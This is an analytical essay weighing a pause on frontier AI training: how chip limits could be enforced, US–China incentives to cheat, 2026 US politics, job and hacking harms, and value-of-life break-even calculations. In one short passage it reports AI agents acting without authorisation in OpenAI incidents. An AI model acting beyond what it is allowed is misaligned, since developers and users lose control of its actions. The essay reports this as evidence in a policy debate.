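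Verification would also be far harder once somebody had trained a dangerous model. Peter Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, so a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy. *AI breakout time* gives another reason to act early. Each model helps researchers build the next one, so a violator who starts from a more capable model needs less time to reach a dangerous one.

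### How efficiency gains shorten the limit

A limit on chips works as long as training a dangerous model takes more chips than a cheater can hide. Training gets more efficient every year, and the threefold gain used earlier is the lowest of the estimates Peter Barnett cites, which go up to sixtyfold.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably spot a data centre with at least 10,000 H100s if its owner doesn't try to hide it, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They caution that this threshold rests on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The table shows how long it would take for a run that now needs 100,000 chips to fit on 10,000, and then on the 16 that MIRI's treaty would let people own without monitoring. These times assume that the chips and the length of the run stay the same.

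| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10,000 chips are enough | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 22 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.1 years |

Such a run would stay above 10,000 chips throughout a ten-year pause only if efficiency improved by no more than 26% a year. That would be a drastic slowdown, though a shortage of chips for experiments would help cause it. A model well beyond Astra would also need more computation to begin with. If it needed ten times as much, at the threefold rate it would come within a cheat's reach 2.1 years later. Under the hardwired pause, hidden training chips would also gradually wear out, with no replacements.

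MIRI proposes restricting the research too. Peter Barnett thinks any halt of more than a few months would need some restriction of this kind. He suggests that governments track leading researchers and interview them regularly. There are so few of them that it might be hard to recruit the best for a secret programme without attracting attention. Monitoring researchers would no longer work once AI systems could do the research themselves, because inspectors couldn't interview every copy of a model.

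### Response to violations

Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis doesn't cover what happens after somebody detects a violation. A government that caught another cheating could demand an inspection, cut off the other's supply of chips, impose sanctions, or resume its own training. The threat to resume training might deter a rival that fears losing a race, but carrying it out would end the pause.

MIRI believes force may be necessary against a state that refuses to comply. Peter Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, could deal with a small number of such states, but warns that this might not work if they had acquired large numbers of untracked chips. Yudkowsky and Soares would go as far as the airstrikes mentioned earlier.

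The threat of military force is most credible against weak countries, which own few chips. The United States and China have the largest AI industries, but both also have nuclear weapons, and each would doubt that the other would risk a war over a data centre. If enforcement carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear war each year, the chance over twenty years would be about 2%. That is not far below the lower estimates of the danger from AI, so the risk of war could cancel much of the benefit of a ban that relied on force.

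### The cost of inspection and the charge of surveillance

Inspecting large data centres would be cheap compared with the losses from a pause. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, about enough for 10,000 H100s. Placing twenty inspectors at each of 1,325 sites, at $200,000 a year per inspector, would cost $5.3 billion a year, or about 1% of the smaller estimate of the first-year loss in output, $410 billion. The same source puts the number of data centres that draw more than 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Inspecting 30,000 of them just as closely would cost $120 billion a year, though many contain no AI chips and would need only an occasional visit.

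At the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, said that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*).

The hardwired-pause plan already contained, in effect, a reply, because it accepts that small models may go undetected and targets only training runs that need enormous installations. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, likewise expects monitoring to have minimal impact on consumer hardware. On this view, a ban would intrude on a person's life about as much as inspections of nuclear power stations do.

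That reply is convincing for a ban adopted now, with limits near the frontier, but it gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Once 1,000 chips are enough to train a dangerous model, inspectors have to enter ordinary commercial buildings. If a single consumer chip were enough, Peter Barnett says, compute-based governance would probably become infeasible. He also mentions having internet providers look for traffic that might reveal scattered computers training a model together. If governments did this and also interviewed scientists about their work, Hodak's phrase would be exaggerated but not absurd. How intrusive enforcement would have to be depends mainly on how well governments limit efficiency gains, and the research restrictions meant to limit them are intrusive too.

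States have secrets too. An army, for example, may run AI chips at a site it doesn't want a rival to enter. *Agreements Have a Clock* cites researchers who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security.

### The incentive to cheat

Every party might prefer that all of them pause, but each might still want to continue while the others wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the American laboratories. A law can solve the problem for companies in one country by binding all of them, but no world government can do the same for the United States and China.

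The hardwired-pause paper answers that the two countries would face the same choice repeatedly. A government that cheats might gain an advantage this year, but if its rival found out, it would lose the agreement and all its future benefits. This deters cheating only if governments expect to be caught and care enough about later years. The paper acknowledges that politicians in both countries may lack that patience.

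In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan tries to calculate how long such a bargain could last. In his example, one country is six months behind and makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader. When the leader pauses, the follower has less left to learn from it and needs twelve months to catch up, which would give the leader time to discover a violation and respond.

But Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. After two years, a secret project could close the gap in 5.7 months. Deterring cheating takes more inspection when the leader has less time to respond. After about 19 months, the burden of inspection would outweigh the benefits of the agreement for at least one country, and the agreement would no longer hold.

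| Change to Gan's example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do safety research that the other can verify | 25.5 months |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspection costs twice as much | It cannot start |

None of these would last the five years that Plan A requires. Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, so month 19 is not a reliable basis for planning. The hardwired pause would also avoid much of the growth in computing power he assumes, because factories would stop making training-capable chips. Efficiency gains would still shorten the time to respond. Inspection costs have a strong effect in his model, which is a good reason to develop verification before a pause begins.

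Gan finds that even when an agreement could hold, a race remains a stable outcome, because a government that expects its rival to race gains nothing by stopping alone.

### The positions of Washington and Beijing

Neither government had agreed to slow AI development by late 2026, according to Nautilus. President Trump mainly argues that the United States must keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China, and he has written of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he also lashed out at Anthropic when its chief executive called for a slower pace.

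After a summit in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. IFP suggests using the dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI abilities and to prepare verification measures. That could save time if both governments later wanted a pause, but it would not commit either government to one.

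China has reasons both to reject a pause and to accept one. A pause would keep it in second place, and it might suspect that this was the purpose. But a pause would also stop the United States from pulling further ahead, which might appeal to China because its main chip maker produces much less than Nvidia. Chinese scholars have noticed that American proposals are hedged. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, for example, observes that Anthropic attached strict limitations to its idea of a pause.

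*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses more hope for regulation within a country than for agreements between countries, though not much for either. But it suggests that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Wesley Holliday, another co-author of the hardwired-pause plan, told Nautilus that political will might be the hardest part of the plan, and that cyberattacks on critical infrastructure could quickly change that will.

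### The November midterms

American politics has moved towards regulation. Krueger reports that Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and that voters sided against the industry on 40 of 41 state and local measures on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on building data centres. Governor Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire adopted the same demand and won re-election.

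Krueger concludes that voters want a pause on AI itself. The polls he cites are better evidence of this than the ballot measures, which can't show it because people may vote against a data centre over its noise or its effect on power bills. He says the polls show support for a pause among Americans of all political views, and that 70% of Democrats would want American companies to pause alone until Congress acts, despite competition from China. Pollsters rarely ask whether people would still support a pause if share prices fell by a quarter, and support might be lower if they did.

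Some politicians now want a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. Abdul El-Sayed, whom Michigan elected as a senator, campaigned for a pause in frontier development and for an agency with the power to order one, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Democrats to put a pause at the top of their agenda on the first day of the new Congress.

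The bipartisan bills are narrower. Before the election, senior senators were negotiating a law that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and let companies appeal in court. A House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security have AI products slowed, suspended or shut down. Both would control finished products, but a company could still train the next model. They already face the same kind of objection as Hodak's from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until March, who predicts that government approval of models will lead to "a surveillance and censorship state".

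Until January 2029, Trump can also veto any ban Congress passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. A formal treaty with China would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The midterms make hearings and narrower laws likely in 2027, but an international ban would probably require Trump to change his mind or a new president to take office.

### Industry and the people who would lose

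AI companies do not all want the same thing. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research internationally. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since called for slower progress too. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that these companies are now large enough to encourage regulation and shape it to prevent competition. They could want both safety and an advantage over smaller rivals, but only a slowdown that leaves them in business would provide both. Hendrycks says he now wants a blunter measure because the companies spent years blocking the narrow technical rules he used to favour.

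Chip makers have more to lose from a pause. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the predictions of doom totally unfounded. On the first trading day after Amodei's essay, Nvidia's shares fell by 3%, AMD's by 4% and Intel's by 6%. One day's share prices are weak evidence of what a pause would cost, but the falls give these companies an obvious reason to lobby against one.

No government could compensate everyone for their losses. McCluskey forecasts a $20 trillion loss in market value, which is more than 60% of what the United States produces in a year, and most voters would object to repaying investors for a risk they chose to take. But a government could afford to pay contractors and lenders half the value of the investment a pause cancelled. Using the earlier estimate of $326 billion in cancelled investment, that would cost $163 billion, or about 0.5% of a year's US output. Such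 payments might keep losses on data centres from spreading to banks, and would give builders and electricians time to find other work.

Other countries would need a reason to cooperate too. Under the hardwired pause, Taiwan and South Korea would get orders for replacement chips. China could get better access to chips in return for giving up training. Krueger argues that inference-only chips can't advance the frontier even if they are smuggled abroad. If that is true, the United States could sell them to China freely.

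### Two arms-control treaties

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. Russia took over the Soviet obligations, and both countries met the limits by the 2001 deadline. They exchanged lists of their weapons, watched each other with satellites, and sent inspectors to count the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992, after defectors had described it.

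Missiles are large, expensive and hard to move unseen, while a germ-weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. Frontier training in 2026 is more like missiles because it needs enormous buildings and chips from a handful of suppliers. Training a dangerous model would be more like making germ weapons if it took only a few hundred chips. START also left both countries with thousands of warheads, so a little cheating could not have changed the balance between them, but one secret training run could matter a great deal if it produced a superintelligence.

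## Estimating the cost of inaction

Going ahead with frontier AI has costs too. Some workers have lost jobs to it, and criminals use it to break into computers. Experts' estimates of the chance that a future system will kill most or all of humanity range from negligible to near certain.

A pause would leave existing models running, so the cost of inaction includes only the extra harm from models not yet trained. The evidence from 2026 comes from models already in use, so it gives only a rough idea of that harm.

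### Job losses

American employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026), a monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 of those cuts, or about 21% (*US-Arbeitsmarkt*, 2026). The share rose to 28% in November. The firm's Andy Challenger said insurers and makers of consumer products had joined technology companies in citing AI (*November layoffs highest in years, report says*, Inland News Today, 2026).

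These figures record what companies announce and the reasons they give. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that it is automating. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so even at face value, the cuts blamed on AI come to less than 1% of the eleven-month total.

Researchers disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to find work. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than that of their peers in less exposed jobs, according to Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026). Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the economists saw no widespread displacement of workers.

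In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of 20- to 24-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14% since 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) notes that the institute has not shown that AI caused the decline, since young Germans are also spending longer in education. Eurofound, a European Union agency, found that hiring in occupations that use a lot of AI had slowed about as much for older workers as for the young.

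Other studies found little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, youth hiring in Canada fell more in jobs with low exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in jobs that AI could more easily take over (from 3.2% to 3%). All these findings could be right, because a graduate who can't get a programming job may take a different one and never count as unemployed.

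People who lose a job to AI can struggle for a long time to find another. Goldman Sachs studied more than 15,000 people who had lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. The official survey doesn't record whether AI was the reason, so the bank scored each job on how well AI could do the work, how widely the industry used AI, and whether the employer had abolished the post. Infobae reports that the 30% with the highest scores took about a month longer than other laid-off workers to find a new job and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be out of work a year later.

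If each of the 142,393 workers eventually lost $100,000 in pay, the total would be about $14 billion. By the earlier estimates, a pause would cost at least $410 billion in its first year, equal to the losses of about four million such workers. Job losses on the present scale therefore can't justify a pause. Future models might replace tens of millions of people, but models that capable would probably also make the economy grow much faster, so stopping them would cost more too.

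### Hacking and disobedient agents

The FBI warned in November 2026 that criminals and state-backed hackers had been using a program called ARTEX since at least August to automate break-ins at organizations including banks, hospitals and energy companies. *'It's not fine'* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) also reports a warning from Google that hackers were using AI to study software updates, identify the flaws they fixed, and attack computers that had not yet installed them.

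AI also helps defenders, who can use it to find flaws before hackers do. Microsoft fixed 1,235 flaws in its November update, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). TechCentral.ie's *AI speeds up the detection of software bugs* (2026) reports that researchers and companies published more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, and that hackers exploited over 1,300 of them.

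*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. If each of the 4,000 costs $200,000 a year, this one bank is spending $800 million a year on repairs. Part of that money buys lasting security, so not all of it is a loss.

AI agents have also acted without authorisation, as in the two OpenAI incidents described earlier. They matter less for the damage they did than as evidence that developers can't reliably control their systems. People who already feared superintelligence will take the incidents as a warning, while sceptics may answer that the company noticed what had happened and stopped the affected work.

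### The November outages

In mid-November 2026, several important computer systems failed within a week. Many people suspected AI, and members of the US government disagreed about whether it was involved.

| Failure | Explanation from the organisation | Suggested link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft email and office software, 11–12 November | A defect introduced in July, extra traffic and too few working servers | Microsoft denied that AI or agents were the cause |
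| Air traffic control network, 13 November | Too much data for old equipment after a contractor installed a new router | The aviation agency found "zero evidence of anything AI-related" |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | An internal software bug | A senator's office blamed hurried repairs of flaws that AI had found |
| A classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | Scheduled maintenance | The director of national intelligence blamed a repair of this kind |

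The air traffic failure stopped departures across the country for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). Apple, Marriott and United Airlines had problems the same week.

Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, made the most direct accusation, saying on television that AI was probably responsible for the outages because programs that rewrite their own code had overwhelmed older systems. He cited an unnamed person in the technology industry, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). Nobody has published evidence for his theory, and the findings at Microsoft and the aviation agency contradict it.

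Senator Mark Warner gave a more plausible explanation. AI finds so many flaws that technicians have to rush the repairs, and some of these break other things. This probably happened at the NSA. KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after repairs to PHP, a programming language in which AI had helped find serious flaws. The evidence about the banks is weaker, because JPMorgan has not said what introduced its bug.

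Some experts doubt that AI had much to do with the outages. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) quotes the engineer Liz Fong-Jones, who thinks they were ordinary cascading failures, in which one broken part overloads the next. Americans reported nearly six million problems to the website Downdetector in seven days, the most in a year. But the site counted three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

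If five major outages occur at random each month, about one week in nine will have three or more, so it isn't clear that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable", as one executive told the Los Angeles Times. The longer lists include failures that Downdetector would not count, such as the one at the NSA, so they can't be compared with Downdetector's usual number.

Even if Warner is right, a pause would not have prevented the outages, because they would have come from flaws that existing models had found. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that he expects repairs to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. Each more capable model could start another peak. A pause would give technicians time to catch up, but they would have to do without the better tools that a new model might bring.

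### The price of a risk of death

Governments often have to decide how much to spend on saving lives. Suppose a town of 100,000 people expects that rebuilding a dangerous junction would prevent one death. If each resident would pay $100 for the work, the town values preventing that death at $10 million. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. They usually estimate it from people's behavior, such as how much extra pay workers require to take dangerous jobs.

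US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American income of about $85,000 a year. If the danger lasts 20 years, each person could spend $5,000 a year to remove it and break even.

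Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its output in the pandemic, when the risk of death was around 0.3%. He admits the comparison is loose, because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. Some of that output would have been lost even without government policy, because frightened people stayed at home.

His 1% is lower than many AI researchers' estimates. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 of them, the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. They answered in 2023, before any of today's models existed, and people who build AI have no proven skill at predicting whether it will kill everyone. The survey therefore shows that many experts worry about the danger, but not how large it is.

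### Jones's model

Jones then asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing the risk, for example by paying for safety research. Spending more leaves people with less to enjoy now but makes them more likely to survive. His formula for the remaining risk can be written as

remaining risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)ᵏ]

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove, ξ is how much of that share disappears when society spends one year's output, and k is total spending in years of output. With Jones's main values, spending one year's output cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's output cuts it only to about 0.63%, because the easiest gains come first.

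| Assumption | Main value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without any spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Part of that share that one year's output would remove (ξ) | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a person's remaining life | $10 million, or 180 years of average consumption | $5 million to $15 million |
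| Years of spending before the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Weight on future generations | None | None |

Under the main assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best spending level falls to 8.3% of output if the risk starts at 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the calculation also counts one future generation as large as the present one.

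Jones doesn't know the true values, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 12.8%. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is at least 1% of output, or more than $310 billion a year.

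These results seem too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. He calculates that removing all the preventable risk would be worth 60% of one year's income. Yet spending 15.8% of income each year for ten years would cost 158% of one year's income and remove only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40% of one year's income. His formula appears to measure spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years, and so to overvalue life by a factor of ten.

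If that is the mistake, a risk of 10% would justify the spending that Jones recommends for 1%, and a risk of 5% would justify spending 8.3% of output a year, as he finds for 0.5%. A risk of 1%, Jones's own figure, would justify no spending, as he finds for 0.1%. Large sums would still be worth spending if the surveyed researchers are right about the danger. The simpler calculation of $100,000 a person is unaffected.

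Jones also assumes that companies will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer, which is a different question from whether to ban it. A government can start with a little spending on safety research and increase it after seeing the results, whereas a ban imposes much of its cost at once and gives up the benefits of new models. In earlier work, Jones found that people might accept fairly large risks from AI if it also helped them live longer.

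### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be dangerous. In the model, each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may cause a disaster. If a disaster happens, every industry using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after finding that they harm learning.

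Waiting helps because people learn from the absence of a disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has about a 5% chance of causing its disaster in any year. The chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3% after 40. Industries that could do little damage should therefore adopt the technology first, and the others should follow as confidence grows.

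Surprisingly, they find that the economy should often switch more slowly when the new technology improves faster. If output grows at 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, all industries should switch within about 40 years. If the new technology raises growth to 3.8%, the switch should take almost 60 years.

A more powerful technology does more damage when something goes wrong. Faster growth also moves more of the benefits into the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. Acemoglu and Lensman value output 4% less for each year people have to wait for it. If output grows at 2.6%, going without the technology for the first year loses about 1.4% of its total value. If it grows at 3.8%, the loss is only 0.2%. Permanent damage would be a much larger loss in both cases.

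This supports building AI and introducing it cautiously, especially where mistakes would be hard to reverse, more than it supports a pause. The technology in the model keeps improving while nobody uses it, so an industry that switches after 40 years gets 40 years of improvements at once. A pause on training would stop the improvements, so people would lose a year of progress for each year they waited. They might also learn less, since nobody can study an AI system that doesn't exist.

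The model does explain why companies may adopt a new technology too fast without regulation. A company receives the profits but bears only part of the damage. A social media company, for instance, could make money from AI-written disinformation that harms a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman also point out that faster adoption could be better if regulation prevented misuse.

### A break-even calculation for a pause

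We can also use the value of a statistical life to calculate how much a pause would have to reduce the risk to be worth its cost. Dividing the cost per person by $10 million gives the smallest worthwhile cut in each person's chance of dying. If a pause costs each American $10,000, it has to lower that chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

There are about 340 million Americans. McCluskey's forecast for a two-year pause, which assumes very fast growth without one, gives three measures of the loss. The table adds two derived from earlier estimates: the higher figure for first-year lost output, and the income lost over twenty years if a two-year pause interrupts growth of 3.5%, the rate Goldman Sachs's forecast implies.

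| Measure of the loss | Total | Per American | Cut in risk needed (percentage points) | Starting risk needed if a pause removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in the first year | $0.8 trillion | $2,400 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| Market value after one year | $12.7 trillion | $37,300 | 0.4 | 3.7% |
| Market value at once | $20.0 trillion | $58,900 | 0.6 | 5.9% |
| Income over twenty years | $26.5 trillion | $77,900 | 0.8 | 7.8% |
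| AI revenue up to 2040 | $111.9 trillion | $329,200 | 3.3 | 33% |

Cutting the risk by 0.6 percentage points would save two million American lives on average. A pause that removed a tenth of the risk would achieve this only if the starting risk was at least about 6%. If the pause removed half of the risk, a starting risk of 1.2% would be enough.

If the risk is 5% or 10%, as the surveyed researchers estimated, and a pause would remove a tenth of it, the pause would cut the risk by 0.5 or 1 percentage points. At 10%, the pause would be worthwhile on every measure in the table except lost revenue. At 5%, it would be worthwhile only on first-year output and on market value after one year. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, it would be worthwhile only on first-year output, and only if it removed at least about a quarter of the risk.

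If AI would have raised growth much more, to 18% a year, a two-year pause would cost about $1,400 trillion over twenty years, or $4.1 million per American. To justify that cost, the pause would have to reduce the risk by 41 percentage points. The 41-point figure is much too high, because the calculation counts a dollar lost by someone 27 times richer the same as a dollar lost today, and because people that rich would pay far more than $10 million to stay alive.

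### What the losses leave out

Market value and revenue are poor measures of how much worse off people would be. When a share falls by $100, its owner loses $100, but a young worker saving for a pension can now buy the share for less. Foreigners also own part of the American market, so some of the losses the table lists as American would fall on them.

Revenue is an even worse measure, because companies spend much of it on chips, electricity and wages. If a company sells $100 of AI services that cost $75 to provide, stopping the sale loses only the $25 profit and whatever the service was worth to the customer beyond its price. The workers and materials that the $75 paid for can eventually be used elsewhere. The $111.9 trillion also includes sales outside the United States.

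The true cost could be higher once customers' gains are counted. A drug that AI discovered might sell for $1,000 and save a life valued at $10 million. The calculation should also include deaths from delayed medicine. If AI would have cut American deaths by 10% as soon as it arrived, a two-year delay would lead to about 600,000 additional deaths. The pause would then have to lower the risk by almost 0.2 percentage points more to be worthwhile, although many of those people would be old and lose fewer years of life.

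The table counts only American lives, but superintelligence would threaten everyone. If governments valued each life in proportion to average income in that person's country, the world's population would be worth roughly four times as much as the American population. A pause that cost the world $20 trillion would then need to lower the risk by only about 0.15 percentage points to justify its cost.

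Economists also derived the $10 million figure from small risks, such as one death in 10,000. A person might pay $1,000 to avoid that risk but could not afford $329,200, almost four years' average income, to avoid a 3.3% risk. For very large losses, the simple division therefore makes a pause look better than people's own choices would.

### Doubts about whether a pause lowers the risk

Nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened, and experts who have read the same arguments still disagree widely. Supporters of a pause answer that a government doesn't need an exact probability and only has to decide whether the risk is above or below a break-even threshold, such as 6%. This helps anyone whose estimate is far from the threshold, but it doesn't settle the matter for someone who thinks the risk could be anywhere from 1% to 20%.

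The share of the risk that a pause would remove is just as uncertain, and fewer people have tried to estimate it. Two extra years might let researchers learn to control superintelligence, or might achieve very little if the important problems appear only in more capable models. Supporters of a pause reply that researchers still don't understand current models, so there is plenty of useful work to do. Researchers could also use the time to build defences that don't depend on solving alignment, such as better protection against hackers and engineered diseases.

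A pause could even increase the danger if it let the least careful developer take the lead in secret. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a pause holds and lowers the risk by one percentage point, and a 30% chance that it fails in this way and raises the risk by 1.5 points. On average it lowers the risk by only 0.25 points, too little to justify a loss of $20 trillion. If the chance of failure were above 40%, the pause would raise the risk on average, and would not be worthwhile even if it cost nothing.

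The end of a pause could also be dangerous, because developers might then make the sudden jump in capability that worries Bostrom. Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limit slowly after the pause, or by restricting the supply of training chips during it, as the hardwired pause would. A slow restart would cost more in lost growth.

Supporters of a pause reply that the present race is dangerous too. Jones told Gilson that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, and that each may decide to race because it thinks it might be safer than the others. A pause that bound all of them would remove the pressure to race, so its effect on the risk depends heavily on whether governments could enforce it.

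### Very small probabilities

Another objection is that anyone can justify almost any policy by describing a large enough disaster. If superintelligence could prevent the birth of a trillion future people, and each life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk by one in a billion would be worth $10 billion. People could make the same argument about asteroids, an escaped virus or a physics experiment, and no government could afford to act on every such claim.

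The break-even calculation avoids most of this problem because it leaves out future generations. For most measures of the loss, it also requires cuts in risk of at least a few tenths of a percentage point. Those cuts are not tiny by the standards of public safety, since governments regulate aircraft and drinking water to prevent much smaller risks. Jones's model doesn't justify every precaution either, because the right amount to spend was zero in a third of his simulations.

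But the chance that a pause would prevent a catastrophe could still be extremely small. Someone might put the danger at 5% and think that a particular pause has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it. The pause would then cut the risk by 0.005 percentage points, a benefit worth $500 per American, which is less than even the lower estimate of lost output in the first year. Anyone who counts a slight chance that a pause saves humanity should also count a slight chance that AI would have stopped a deadly pandemic during the years of waiting.

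## Comparing a ban with narrower measures and a later stop

Even if a pause passes the break-even test, a less disruptive measure might remove as much of the danger. American states and cities have started to block new data centres, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed ways to slow frontier development without stopping it. Other proposals would require companies to show that a model is safe before they sell it, or would delay a stop until AI does much of the research itself.

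### Bans on new data centres

On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to halt large new data centres, for up to a year, according to the Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's order covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) reports that projects needing more than 12 gigawatts in total, not all of them data centres, were waiting to connect to the state's grid. Legislators in fourteen states had introduced restrictions of their own.

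New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, has promised a similar order on her first day in office. Lawmakers there are discussing a moratorium of about 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that local governments in California passed or proposed at least 26 bans, moratoria and resolutions between June and October. Oakland's moratorium lasts only 45 days. The state government instead passed seven laws requiring data centres to report their power and water use and pay for the strain they put on the grid (Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers*, 2026).

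These halts cost the country little as long as developers can build elsewhere in it. A 500-megawatt data centre costs about $20 billion, based on a rough industry figure of $40 billion a gigawatt including chips. If three-quarters of that is spent on imports, as Furman estimates for data centres in general, the project adds about $5 billion to American output. If the developer moves it from New York to Ohio, New York loses most of that $5 billion, but the United States loses almost nothing.

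A national moratorium on building data centres would cost much more than a ban on training. It could stop more construction, because companies also build data centres to run finished models. If it cancelled everything the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026, output would fall by about $180 billion, compared with $82 billion in the earlier estimate for a pause. It would also hurt AI's users by making computing scarcer for everyone while the laboratories go on training, whereas a ban on training would free chips and make existing models cheaper to use.

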